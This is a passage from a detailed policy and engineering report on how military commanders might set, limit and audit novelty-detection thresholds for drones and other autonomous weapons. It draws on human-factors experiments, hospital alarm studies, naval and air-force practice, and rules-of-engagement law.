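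Moving from a patrol to a strike changes the penalties but not the traffic, so it requires the kind of adjustment the students made least well. If a commander moved the threshold a quarter of the ideal distance, roughly as the students did in the first experiment, it would go from 1.45 to 1.05 instead of the ideal −0.16. Penalties on the strike would then total about 1,850 per 1,000 vehicles, compared with 2,977 if the commander kept the patrol's setting and 980 if an operator checked every picture.

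Botzer and colleagues describe a more encouraging 1998 study by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen. People who adjusted their own warning thresholds moved them in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, but still performed almost as well as people whose thresholds a computer had optimised.

Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, tested whether people can tell which setting suits them. Forty-seven participants, mostly students, corrected texts with a simulated spell-checker at two settings. The more sensitive setting flagged more of the misspellings but also more correct words. On easy texts, the more skilled editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the less skilled did better with the other. The 35 participants who preferred one of the settings were not significantly more likely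 to prefer the one that had worked better for them, and better spellers were no more likely to do so than weaker ones.

Gadala and colleagues found only weak evidence that the best setting depended on skill alone, since the effect appeared on just one of two measures of ability and only for easy texts. They found stronger evidence when they considered skill and text difficulty together. This matters for novelty detectors because the cost formula doesn't account for differences between operators, and a tired or inexperienced operator may need a different threshold.

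### Nurses and soldiers

Intensive-care nurses adjust alarm limits as part of their job. Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, examined a month of heart-rate alarms from 337 patients at a university hospital. The default limits were 50 and 130 beats per minute. Staff changed the limits for 51% of the patients, making the first change after a median of 17.9 hours. The median change was only 5 beats per minute for the upper limit and 1 for the lower.

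The more often an alarm sounded, the sooner staff adjusted it, which fits Meyer and Sheridan's point about false alerts. But the adjustments did not reduce the rate of alarms. In one case, staff lowered a limit from 50 to 48, and the alarm sounded 41 more times in the next 2.6 hours. The nurses did not raise their thresholds nearly as far as the crew in the calculation above, perhaps because a missed emergency is much more noticeable at a bedside than on a distant road.

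The dislike of false alerts is partly justified. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) worked with a US Army laboratory to test displays that mark targets in a soldier's view. The 140 participants, students and online workers, searched pictures of grassland for tanks. The display left tanks unmarked for some participants and marked houses as tanks for others. The false marks harmed participants' search more than the missing marks did, even when the number of errors was the same.

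A commander should count the operator's lost attention as part of the harm of a nuisance alert, which raises the best threshold. The type of error had a large effect on participants' performance but less effect on their trust in the display or their sense of how hard they were working, so they may not have noticed how much the errors affected them. An operator's opinion of a setting may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works.

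### From students to commanders

Botzer's students knew the exact base rate and penalties and learned of every miss within seconds, which no commander does. Many had also taken statistics courses. For these reasons, people may set thresholds less well in the field than they did in the experiments.

The students worked alone and typically took 10 to 17 seconds to choose a setting. A commander's staff may have hours to plan a mission and can calculate the threshold instead of judging it by eye. The experiments are therefore better evidence about an operator moving a slider during a mission than about a headquarters that uses the formula. A staff would still need to find out about misses. On Guam, the local facility, the regional office and a technical centre had reportedly all agreed to the change to the warning system. According to the official findings in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022),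 the regulator's quality assurance for that system was inadequate.

Research on soldiers is at an earlier stage. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that researchers validated the usual questionnaires about trust in automation mainly on civilians and on young military personnel with little operational experience. Their US Army team collected data from 114 soldiers during exercises, simulations and live-fire events with armed drones and robots. The team's first analysis suggested that its new questionnaire might not measure trust clearly either.

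The best argument for having commanders choose the threshold is that they know things the developers' images don't show. They may know that a road runs past a grain depot, that families are leaving a village on tractors, or that troops under fire cannot wait for an operator to check a picture. *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an opinion article in War on the Rocks by a military pilot and a data engineer, gives the example of a soldier who knows that local fighters wear a particular style of clothing. The article offers no data, but software trained elsewhere could easily lack this information.

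Good information can make up for imprecise threshold adjustments. If the harvest raises the share of unfamiliar vehicles a patrol encounters from 2% to 20%, keeping the old threshold results in 1,220 units of harm per 1,000 vehicles, compared with 480 at the best threshold. A commander who moved the threshold only half as far as necessary would reduce the total to about 640, removing more than three-quarters of the avoidable harm.

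Moving the threshold the same distance in the wrong direction would bring the average cost to about 2,130. If commanders did that 30% of the time, as in the study by Lehto and colleagues, the average cost would be about 1,090, only a little better than leaving the threshold alone. Most of the benefit of local knowledge depends on moving the threshold in the right direction, which the formula does automatically once someone supplies the new base rate. Commanders are best at supplying such estimates, and the experiments found that turning them into a setting is what people do worst.

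Hospital studies also offer some support for local judgment. Interviews in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* found that experienced nurses widen the limits for stable patients and set them carefully for critically ill ones. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* found that limits tailored to patients' conditions gave staff a lower mental workload than the manufacturer's defaults. A review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, cites a study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by about 15% cut alarms that required no action by up to 43%. These results concern unnecessary alarms, which staff can see. Wider limits nearly always produce fewer alarms, so a fall in alarms is an improvement only if staff have not also missed more emergencies.

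### Training, feedback and displays

There is little evidence that ordinary training is enough. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, a pilot project in a transplant and cardiac intensive-care unit, found that new default settings and standard staff training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue. The War on the Rocks article proposes classes in probability and psychology for soldiers, and an "application translator" in each unit who understands both the software and the mission. These ideas are sensible, but the article does not test them.

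Feedback can help people choose better thresholds when it is complete and they get enough of it. In *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, participants were too cautious at first, but after about ten blocks of trials their thresholds were close to optimal. However, they were choosing when to respond themselves, not setting a machine's threshold. Botzer's students received feedback on all 40 products in each batch and still gave the penalties too little weight.

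A crew could get some of the missing feedback by checking a random sample of the vehicles the detector did not flag. At the patrol's best threshold, about one in 160 of those vehicles is a miss, so an operator who spent ten seconds on each picture would find a miss about every 26 minutes. This would also let the commander estimate the miss rate without waiting for harm to occur.

Displays have better experimental support, but the type of display matters. Botzer and colleagues gave one group of students no extra information, showed a second group the detector's error rates at each threshold, and showed a third how often its red and green marks would be correct. The average losses per product were as follows.

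| Information shown | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Error rates | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| How often each mark is correct | 8.7 | 7.5 |

Showing students how often the marks were correct produced a statistically significant improvement in both experiments, while showing error rates did so only in the second. Showing how often the marks were correct helped students respond to changes in the base rate but not to changes in the penalties. Many said they had aimed for about 95% on one of the displayed percentages and 85% on the other, whatever the penalties were.

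That habit would be dangerous on a mission where unfamiliar vehicles are rare. Even at the patrol's best threshold, only 16% of alerts are correct. A crew that insisted on 80% would set the threshold at about 3.3 and catch only 2 of the 20 unfamiliar vehicles. Botzer and colleagues warn that their advice to show these percentages may not apply when the base rate is very low. Where possible, they would prefer software to calculate and set the threshold.

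Showing soldiers how uncertain the software is about a target can also have unwanted effects. Gardony, Whitig and Okano tested this in virtual reality for the US Army (*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, 2024). Thirty-six soldiers, 29 of whom remained in the analysis, judged from camouflage whether an approaching figure was friendly or hostile. In some trials, a bar or a row of ten dots showed the software's changing estimate of the threat.

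The displays did not clearly improve accuracy. Without them, soldiers were cautious about calling a clearly marked figure an enemy, and they made fewer mistakes when they did so than when they called one friendly. With either display, they lost that caution for figures that first appeared far away. For those figures, 18% of "enemy" judgments were wrong without a display and 33% with the dots, although the margins of error were wide. The soldiers set no thresholds, and Gardony and colleagues warn that a laboratory cannot reproduce real decisions about lethal force. But a novelty detector's display could have the same effect if a crew looked less carefully because a howitzer label was not flagged.

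## How a commander's setting can be built and limited

Commanders are better at estimating conditions on the road than at turning those estimates into a threshold, so they should enter the estimates and software should calculate the threshold. No public source describes a fielded weapon or drone that lets commanders set a novelty threshold, although classified systems may do so. The nearest evidence comes from proposals, laboratory methods and older military systems with settings that crews or headquarters can change.

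Diplomats are familiar with the idea of controlling weapons through their settings. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists control over a weapon's parameters as one of three main ways to limit autonomous weapons. The other two are control over where the weapons are used and human interaction with them during use.

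### Four kinds of input

A commander could enter the threshold itself, a tolerable number of alerts, a tolerance for risk or the name of a mission.

| Input | Example | What the commander must know | What others must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw threshold | 1.45 | How the detector scores vehicles, the base rate and the cost of each error | Nothing |
| Tolerated alert rate | 120 alerts in two hours | How many pictures the operator can check | Recent scores |
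| Risk tolerance | A miss is as bad as 20 nuisance alerts | How bad each error would be | The base rate and test scores |
| Mission mode | "Patrol" | Which mission on the list fits best | A threshold for each mode |

A raw threshold is the easiest control to build but the hardest to use, because the commander has to do the whole calculation and redo it whenever the developer retrains the network and the scores change.

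A commander needs to know much less to set a tolerated alert rate. The software sorts recent scores and sets the threshold so that only the tolerated share of them exceeds it. If the drone in the toy model passes 1,000 vehicles in two hours and the operator can check 120 pictures in that time, the threshold is 1.24, and the detector catches about 15 of the 20 unfamiliar vehicles.

But when the harvest begins, this control moves the threshold the wrong way. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are now unfamiliar, they use up most of the 120 alerts, so the software raises the threshold to 1.99 and the detector misses half of the unfamiliar vehicles. On a patrol, the cost rule would instead lower the threshold from 1.45 to 0.20. Limiting only nuisance alerts avoids the problem, because the number of unfamiliar vehicles doesn't affect the share of familiar ones that the detector flags. To apply that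 limit, the software needs a set of scores from familiar vehicles, or an operator who records which flags were mistaken.

The commander could also enter a tolerated miss rate, provided the software has some way to get data on misses. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), in which "false positive" means a missed novelty, describes one. A person labels every flagged input, plus a small random sample of the inputs that the detector accepted as familiar. The software uses those labels to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold and adds a margin for chance. It then picks a threshold at which the estimate plus the margin stays within the commander's limit.

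Misses are rare, so finding them by checking unflagged pictures is slow. If the operator on the patrol checked one unflagged picture in 20, that would add 46 pictures to the 86 alerts per 1,000 vehicles. Finding ten misses would still take nearly 70 hours of flying. Until then, the software would have to allow a wide margin for chance, so it would flag more vehicles than necessary.

*ASAT* (2025) adjusts the novelty score as well as the threshold while the detector is in use. The method guarantees that one type of error stays within a set limit throughout, but the guarantee assumes expert labels and stable conditions. The paper suggests restarting the method when conditions shift, and leaves changes such as those in sensor noise and resolution to future work. Because the score keeps changing, the meaning of a raw number such as 1.45 could change too, so commanders and testers would have to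 specify error rates instead.

A risk tolerance fits the cost rule most closely, since the commander supplies the ratio of the two costs and intelligence staff supply the base rate. It could take the form of a dial. Suppose 0 means that a miss is as bad as 1,000 nuisance alerts and 100 means that it is as bad as 10. If equal turns of the dial divide the ratio by equal factors, and 2% of vehicles are unfamiliar, then

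threshold = −0.51 + 0.023 × dial setting.

The patrol's ratio of 20 corresponds to a setting of 85, and the strike's ratio of 500 to a setting of 15. A dial that lowered the ratio by the same amount at each step would be much harder to use, because the first half of its range would move the threshold by 0.34 and the second half by almost 2.

Mission modes require the least from the commander, because someone has already chosen the costs. A short menu can cover a wide range of conditions. Two missions and three levels of unfamiliar traffic (0.2%, 2% and 20%) make six modes, and for any traffic between those extremes, the nearest mode's threshold is within about 0.6 of the best one. On the patrol, an error of that size adds at most about 30% to the cost. The danger is that a crew whose mission isn't on the list, such as a strike beside a refugee route, will pick "strike" because it is the closest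 option.

A headquarters with hours to plan could reasonably enter the cost ratio and the expected traffic, but a crew that has to change the setting in flight would do better with modes.

### The Army's proposed risk dial

The most detailed public design for a commander's risk dial comes from the US Army War College. *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, 2022) proposes a controller to speed up targeting in a large war, where a force might face thousands of targets a day. If analysts had to check every target the software detected, targets would wait in a queue. The controller decides, for each target, how many intermediate steps need a human check. A human always makes the final decision to fire.

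Lowrance and colleagues decided against letting commanders adjust the classifier's confidence threshold directly, because commanders would not find it intuitive to relate the risk they will accept to a confidence score. They also thought a system with a single input could respond only in simple ways. Their controller therefore has two inputs, each from 0 to 100: the software's confidence in the target and the commander's risk tolerance, which the commander sets with a knob. The confidence varies from target to target, but the commander may leave the knob in one place for some time.

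The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. A risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". Risk tolerance and confidence have three categories each, which gives nine rules. The rules set human involvement to maximum when both inputs are low, moderate when both are moderate, and minimum when both are high.

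With inputs of 33 and 66, four rules apply at once. Each gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The controller scores minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1, and takes the weighted average. Suppose that high confidence with moderate tolerance calls for minimum involvement, moderate confidence with low tolerance for maximum, and high confidence with low tolerance for moderate. The average is then

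0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5.

An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate, so this target gets moderate involvement.

At the maximum level, a person verifies the output of every stage. At the minimum level, software handles everything up to the final authorization. The moderate level works like the minimum, except that a person must inspect the result if either the classifier's confidence or the software's assessment of risk to civilians and friendly forces fails a strict test.

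Lowrance and colleagues report no test results and leave experiments to future work, including tests of whether a knob like this would increase commanders' trust. They also suggest that a learning system could eventually replace the nine rules. Its rewards would depend on whether a person later had to correct its decisions.

The design's fuzzy categories smooth the inputs, but the output still has sharp cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.75, so a small turn of the knob can remove several human checks. The knob also has no unit. Two commanders who want the same sensitivity may set it to 33 and 60, and neither number corresponds to how many extra checks would be worth making to prevent a wrong strike. Every setting of the dial in the previous example has a definite meaning because it corresponds to a cost ratio.

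The controller also acts on target confidence, not novelty. The combine harvester that the classifier labelled a howitzer with confidence 0.96 would count as high confidence, and with a high risk tolerance it would reach the officer who authorizes the strike without anyone having checked the label. Lowrance and colleagues recognise that classifiers make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, such as partly hidden targets in winter when the system was trained on exposed targets in summer. They recommend collecting new images and retraining. The design allows more inputs, so a novelty score could be added as a third, but with three categories for each input the number of rules would rise from nine to 27.

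### Settings that crews load before a fight

Warships have had commander-set automation for decades. Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system, acts on "doctrine", a set of parameters that the crew chooses in advance and enters into the system. Calfee's (2003) Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, describes several types of doctrine.

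Weapons doctrine specifies what makes an approaching aircraft or missile an imminent threat. When a contact meets those conditions, the system either prepares a missile and waits for someone to press the button or completes the engagement itself, depending on what the crew has entered. Identification doctrine automatically classifies contacts, typically airliners, by altitude, speed and course. Drop-track doctrine removes radar clutter before it reaches the crew's screens. A novelty filter that discards detections does a similar job and carries the same risk of removing something real.

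A US military specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, likewise refers to crews inserting doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". Crews therefore have a long-standing way to choose both the conditions and the response, which a threshold slider would not allow. The conditions are also quantities that sailors understand, such as range and speed, whereas no ship or drone crew understands a novelty score as intuitively.

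Calfee also built a simulation of a cruiser's air-defence team, in which the threat levels are a good example of named modes. The simulated team adds up points for each piece of evidence about an aircraft. A hostile type of radar is worth 300 points, medium altitude 60, medium speed 60, an approaching course 50 and the lack of a friendly reply on the military identification system 50, for a total of 520. At threat level White, an aircraft needs 600 points to count as hostile, so this one is only "suspect". The threshold is 500 at Yellow, which makes the same aircraft hostile, and 450 at Red.

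The user sets the threat level by picking a colour and never has to see the numbers. In the simulation, a higher threat level also makes hostile aircraft more likely to attack, so lowering the threshold makes sense. On a real ship, the threat level would be someone's estimate, and a wrong colour would shift every classification at once. The point values are specific to the simulation, and Calfee had time to train the classifier only moderately.

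Outsiders can learn little about the settings crews use. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, investigators used the ship's data tapes to analyse, among other things, which doctrine the crew had entered and enabled. The public version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) leaves the findings on combat systems doctrine blank.

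In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, after mistaking it for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister reporting to Parliament, listed the "wide classification criteria" programmed into Patriot among several contributory factors, along with the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment. According to FlightGlobal, the British report said the criteria should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". Wider criteria identify more missiles but also mistake more friendly aircraft for missiles, so criteria that make sense against an enemy with many anti-radiation missiles can be a bad choice against one with few.

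The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for international talks on autonomous weapons, instead emphasises operator error in Patriot's accidental shoot-downs of friendly aircraft. Better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent such error. This is compatible with the UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary*, which also includes crew training among the causes. But training helps crews deal with a badly chosen setting only if they can see the setting and know what it should be.

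### Changing the settings at a specialist centre

Electronic warfare offers a model for making the choice at a level between the developer and the commander. A warplane's electronic-warfare equipment identifies radars by comparing their signals with a stored library, which goes out of date when an enemy changes its radars. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), a mandatory US manual, sets out how to update the library.

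The process can begin with a complaint from an aircrew. Its unit sends a change request, for example because a new threat has appeared, the environment has changed or the unit wants to use the equipment in a new way. A major command, the headquarters responsible for that type of force, validates the request. A reprogramming centre, staffed by engineers and by operational and intelligence specialists, then works out the effect of the problem and recommends new data, new hardware, different tactics or no action. It also recommends interim measures to the units.

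If new data is needed, the centre builds the change, tests it in the laboratory and, where necessary, in flight, and describes the effects of both loading and not loading it. The headquarters then issues a message that the manual calls "authorization, not direction". A commander makes the final decision on which software to load, and the unit reports within 72 hours of finishing the installation.

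In an emergency, the centre works around the clock and aims to release a change within 24 hours of validation. The goal for urgent changes is 72 hours, while routine ones wait for a scheduled update. The centre sends emergency data to the field before testing whether it works with the ground equipment that loads and checks it. The Department of the Air Force does not treat a change to mission data alone as a modification of the aircraft. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not make this distinction for thresholds.

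A similar centre could hold a novelty detector's calibration images, add pictures of harvesters when a unit reports them, and issue a new table of thresholds and error rates. It would have the developer's technical knowledge and regular contact with forces in the field. The commander would still decide whether to load the table and which row to use.

Even a three-day delay can cause a lot of harm when traffic changes suddenly. If the share of unfamiliar vehicles on a patrol rises from 2% to 20%, keeping the old threshold adds 740 units of harm per 1,000 vehicles. For a drone that passes 2,000 vehicles a day, that adds up to about 4,400 units in three days, equivalent to the harm from 220 wrong reports. A commander who can lower the threshold within an approved range can avoid most of that harm while the centre prepares a better detector.

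The Air Force has also found its reprogramming process slow. *RAND Report Highlights Need for Software Upgrades to USAF's Electronic Warfare* (Bennet, 2023) describes four case studies that pointed to a need for upgrades so the service could respond faster. *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* (Aronson, 2023) describes a quicker process that the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing was testing in exercises. It includes a "risk matrix" that the wing uses to balance speed against thorough review and to inform commanders of the risk in a change. According to *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the wing's commander was still looking for software to automate the work and had found none convincing.

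### How wide the approved range can be

Testers can certify error rates over a range of thresholds, and software can then reject any setting outside that range. For the strike, the range may be very narrow. Its upper end depends on how often the detector misses unfamiliar vehicles. If the limit on misses is 1.5% and testers have run the detector on 20,000 such vehicles, they can approve thresholds up to about −0.21.

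The lower limit on the threshold depends on the operator, who takes ten seconds to check each picture. If the threshold is below about −0.57, alerts arrive faster than one person can check them, and the queue grows for as long as the traffic continues. To keep the average wait to 45 seconds, the threshold has to stay above −0.36. The approved range therefore runs from −0.36 to −0.21. With only 200 test vehicles, the upper limit would fall below the lower limit, leaving no acceptable setting.

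A commander with a range this narrow has hardly any choice of threshold. If the harvest begins and the cost rule gives −1.41, which is outside the slider's range, the commander needs more operators, a better sensor or a different plan. On the patrol, where the commander might accept misses of up to 40%, the range would run from −0.36 to 1.75, which includes both the usual setting of 1.45 and the harvest setting of 0.20.

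Permission to change a setting can depend on the direction of the change. If a flag sends a picture to an operator, lowering the threshold only adds work, so the operator could reasonably be allowed to lower it to the bottom of the range. Raising it lets more unfamiliar vehicles through unflagged, so that should require approval from the commander who accepted the risk. This arrangement would be wrong for a filter that discards flagged detections, because lowering the threshold would then discard more detections of real howitzers.

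The drone should confirm who sent any new setting before accepting it. Otherwise, an enemy could bypass the detector by sending a false threshold. According to the 2018 United States paper, officials must verify anti-tamper mechanisms and information security before fielding weapons that use autonomy in new ways.

### Expiry and lost communications

Each setting should expire. The drone can store the threshold with the mission, the area, the start and end times, the detector's software version and the name of whoever approved it. If any of these no longer matches, the setting lapses. This record would also be useful to an inquiry.

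Once a setting has lapsed, a scout drone can return to a default and tell its crew. An armed drone should stop attacking until someone renews the setting. The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within the time, area and other constraints that commanders and operators intend. If a weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input. Stopping attacks when a threshold expires fits that rule well, although the rule does not mention thresholds.

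Losing the radio link is harder to handle, because the strike threshold of −0.16 depends on an operator checking each flagged picture, which nobody can do without a link. If the drone keeps that threshold and breaks off the attack at the first flag, it will examine fewer than two vehicles on average, since it flags 57% of them.

Recalculating the threshold after the link is lost gives a worse result. When every flag means a lost sortie, the cost rule sets the threshold even higher than the patrol's, so the drone would miss many more unfamiliar vehicles while no one is supervising it. The calculation is consistent, but it uses the commander's cost estimates for a supervised attack. It is safer to decide before take-off that losing the link suspends attacks, and to let the drone keep observing or fly home. If troops depend on the strike, the commander could approve a separate "no link" mode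 in advance, with its own threshold and a smaller area.

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was operating alone because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. It had the same wide criteria but less contact with people who might have recognised the aircraft. A setting may be acceptable only when the unit has outside help, so the approval should specify whether the unit has a communications link.

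### How adjustable settings go wrong

An adjustable threshold can fail in ways that a fixed one does not. A fixed threshold can be wrong for the mission, but it is the same in every unit and stays where the testers set it.

Suppose two units watch similar roads, one with a threshold of 1.0 and the other with 2.0. Per 1,000 vehicles, the first unit reports about 172 flags and the second 32. A headquarters that compares the reports may conclude that strange vehicles are gathering on the first road. About a third of unfamiliar vehicles would get a flag from one unit but not the other, so a harvester could lose its flag by driving into the next sector.

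Units on different roads may have good reason to use different thresholds, so forcing them all to use the same one would be a poor solution. Units can send the novelty score and the current threshold with each report, so that headquarters can recalculate the flags using one threshold for all of them. They can also report each change of setting, as Air Force units report each new software load. A drone could send that report automatically within seconds.

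A setting left over from the last mission is easier to prevent and potentially more harmful. Leaving the patrol's threshold in place for the strike would roughly quadruple the harm. Software updates can preserve such mistakes, as happened with the inhibited warning system on Guam. The simplest protection is to clear the setting after every flight and keep the weapon from arming until the crew enters a new one. The crew should also have to confirm the mission by name, since people who see "1.45" on a screen every day may accept it without thinking.

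An enemy can also push the threshold up without touching the software, by triggering extra alerts. Suppose it adds 200 old trucks with odd panels to the patrol's 1,000 vehicles. They score like unfamiliar vehicles, but the network correctly labels them as trucks, so flagging them only wastes an operator's time. If the software limits alerts to 120 in two hours, it raises the threshold from 1.24 to 2.09, and the share of dangerous novelties it misses rises from 22% to 54%.

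A human crew might do the same thing out of irritation. The cost rule is less prone to this, but not immune. On the patrol, the wasted checks would justify raising the threshold from 1.45 to 1.79, and with 400 such trucks the checks would be as bad as the misses they could prevent, so the detector would no longer be worth using. On the strike, where each miss is as bad as 500 nuisance alerts, even 400 trucks would raise the best threshold only from −0.16 to −0.14. The operator would still face hundreds of extra pictures, so the unit would need more people to check them or software that groups similar ones.

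An approved range limits how far an enemy can push the setting. A rule against raising the threshold solely because of the number of alerts would also help. Before raising it, the crew would have to check a sample of unflagged vehicles and find out what was causing the flags. A sudden run of alerts about trucks with odd panels is also information about the enemy, and intelligence staff should see the alerts before anyone adjusts the detector to stop them.

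## Turning rules of engagement into threshold settings

Rules of engagement narrow the choice of detector settings before a commander enters a cost ratio or picks a mission mode. These orders state when, where and against whom a military unit may use force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in Deptula's *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to follow them. The directive gives no method for turning the orders into a detector setting, so the commander's staff has to devise one.

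### What the orders contain

The standing rules for US forces date from 2005 and are partly secret, but the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference book for US military lawyers, reprints unclassified parts. By default, the rules allow any lawful weapon or tactic that no higher authority has restricted. Rules for a particular mission can then put a class of target off limits, confine attacks to an area, or ban a tactic such as firing artillery at something nobody can observe.

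If a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile, US troops may attack its members because of who they are, unless they are surrendering or too sick or wounded to fight. Troops may attack anyone else only in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent force. The label "howitzer" may therefore be enough to permit an attack on a declared enemy force, but in other cases it is only one piece of evidence about what the crew intends.

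The US Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules of engagement. Only the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander can grant certain permissions. Lower commanders can add restrictions for their own units, but must notify the Secretary if they tighten rules the Secretary approved. No mission rule limits a unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit.

The standards for identifying a target express the required certainty in words and give no percentage. In Afghanistan and Iraq, US forces used a standard called positive identification. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) gives its definition as a "reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military one. The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and a 2013 US policy on counterterrorism strikes outside active battlefields required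 "near certainty".

Soldiers have to remember the rules under stress, so the handbook recommends short, direct sentences, with tactics and weapon-safety procedures kept in other documents. On that advice, a threshold of 1.45 would go in a technical annex rather than in the rules of engagement, because most readers wouldn't know what it meant and the next software update could make it wrong. The annex would also give the serial number of the rules the threshold implements, so that someone checks the threshold when those rules change.

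### How a rule changes the threshold

A rule can change the cost of a miss. For example, if the rules permit attacks, the strike's cost applies instead of the patrol's. The staff works out what would happen to a harvester that the detector failed to flag, and the commander judges how bad that would be, so nobody has to put a number on a legal phrase. The expected-cost rule then gives the threshold.

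A rule can also change what happens after the detector raises a flag. Suppose an operator may approve ordinary attacks, but the rules reserve doubtful ones for a brigade commander. A flag on a strike then takes five minutes of a senior officer's time instead of ten seconds of an operator's. If a nuisance alert therefore counts 30 times as heavily in the calculation, the best threshold rises from −0.16 to 1.54. The detector then misses 32% of unfamiliar vehicles instead of 1.5%, so fewer doubtful targets get the extra care the rule was meant to ensure.

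A maximum threshold prevents this. The rules state the highest acceptable miss rate, and testers find the threshold that corresponds to it. The commander may go below that threshold but not above it:

threshold used = the lower of the least-cost threshold and the maximum.

The order should state the limit as a miss rate, not as a score. With a limit of 1.5%, the brigade commander would still see nearly all the unfamiliar vehicles, however busy the headquarters was.

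### The same road under three sets of rules

Suppose the drone watches the usual road, where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are unfamiliar.

Under surveillance-only rules, nobody may attack anything, so errors do the same harm as on the patrol and the threshold is again 1.45. A flag sends the picture to an operator and marks the sighting as unconfirmed.

Under self-defence rules, the drone protecting a column of troops may attack only in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A wrong label can still do harm. If a combine harvester is labelled "howitzer", an operator may mistake its long grain-unloading pipe, as it swings, for a gun turning towards the troops. If the commander considers a miss as bad as 50 nuisance alerts, the threshold is 0.99.

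Here a flag should warn the operator not to rely on the label, but it should not block fire, because an unfamiliar enemy vehicle can also shoot. If a flag did block defensive fire, and the commander judged each block to be as bad as 100 picture checks, the threshold would rise to 3.29. The detector would then flag only 2 of the 20 unfamiliar vehicles.

For a deliberate strike near a village, the rules allow attacks on howitzers but require the detector to miss no more than 1% of unfamiliar vehicles. This limit lowers the threshold from its least-cost value of −0.16 to −0.33, or to about −0.37 with a margin for sampling error in a test on 20,000 unfamiliar vehicles. A flag suspends the attack until a person has identified the vehicle.

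| | Surveillance only | Self-defence | Strike near civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force allowed | None | Against a hostile act or intent | Against howitzers |
| Threshold | 1.45 | 0.99 | −0.37 |
| Effect of a flag | Operator checks the report | Operator gets a warning about the label | Attack waits for a person to identify the vehicle |
| Nuisance alerts per 1,000 vehicles | 72 | 158 | 631 |
| Misses per 1,000 vehicles | 5.8 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

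A harvester that scores 1.2 would appear in the surveillance report as a howitzer. It would trigger a warning under the self-defence rules and a pause in the attack under the strike rules.

With a 1% limit, one operator could barely keep up, and pictures would wait 47 seconds on average. A 0.5% limit would lower the threshold to about −0.64, and one operator could no longer keep up. Whoever sets the limit in the rules therefore also decides, perhaps without realising it, how many operators a strike needs.

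### Writing the rules as software constraints

A more ambitious approach is to put the rules themselves into the weapon. In 2009, Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype called the ethical governor for a simulated drone, with US Army funding. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out, and blocks any attack that breaks a rule.

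Each rule becomes a constraint that either prohibits or requires an action. The constraint has a logical formula, a plain-language description and a setting that turns it on or off for the mission. Constraints based on the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and the design requires special two-key permission to change them. The mission's rules of engagement go into short-term memory.

When the drone proposes an attack, the governor first checks that the recognition software's certainty about the target's identity meets a threshold that someone set for that class of object before the mission. The governor then looks for any active prohibition that the attack would break. If it finds none, it checks that at least one active obligation requires the attack. Finally, it searches the available weapons and release points for a combination with an acceptable level of civilian harm.

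In one simulation, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral inside the zone where the drone could attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so a prohibition blocked the strike. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. An obligation to attack convoys applied, and the governor found a release point that spared both buildings, though the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi. The weapon data and the table of acceptable harm were hypothetical.

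The three sets of rules above would be fairly easy to enter. For surveillance, the staff could switch off every obligation, and the governor would block all attacks whatever the threshold. For the strike, the staff could add a prohibition on attacking any vehicle that the novelty detector has flagged and no person has identified. Without that prohibition, the harvester labelled "howitzer" with confidence 0.96 might well pass the identity check. Arkin and colleagues describe accurate target recognition, with a measure of its uncertainty, as a major assumption of their research.

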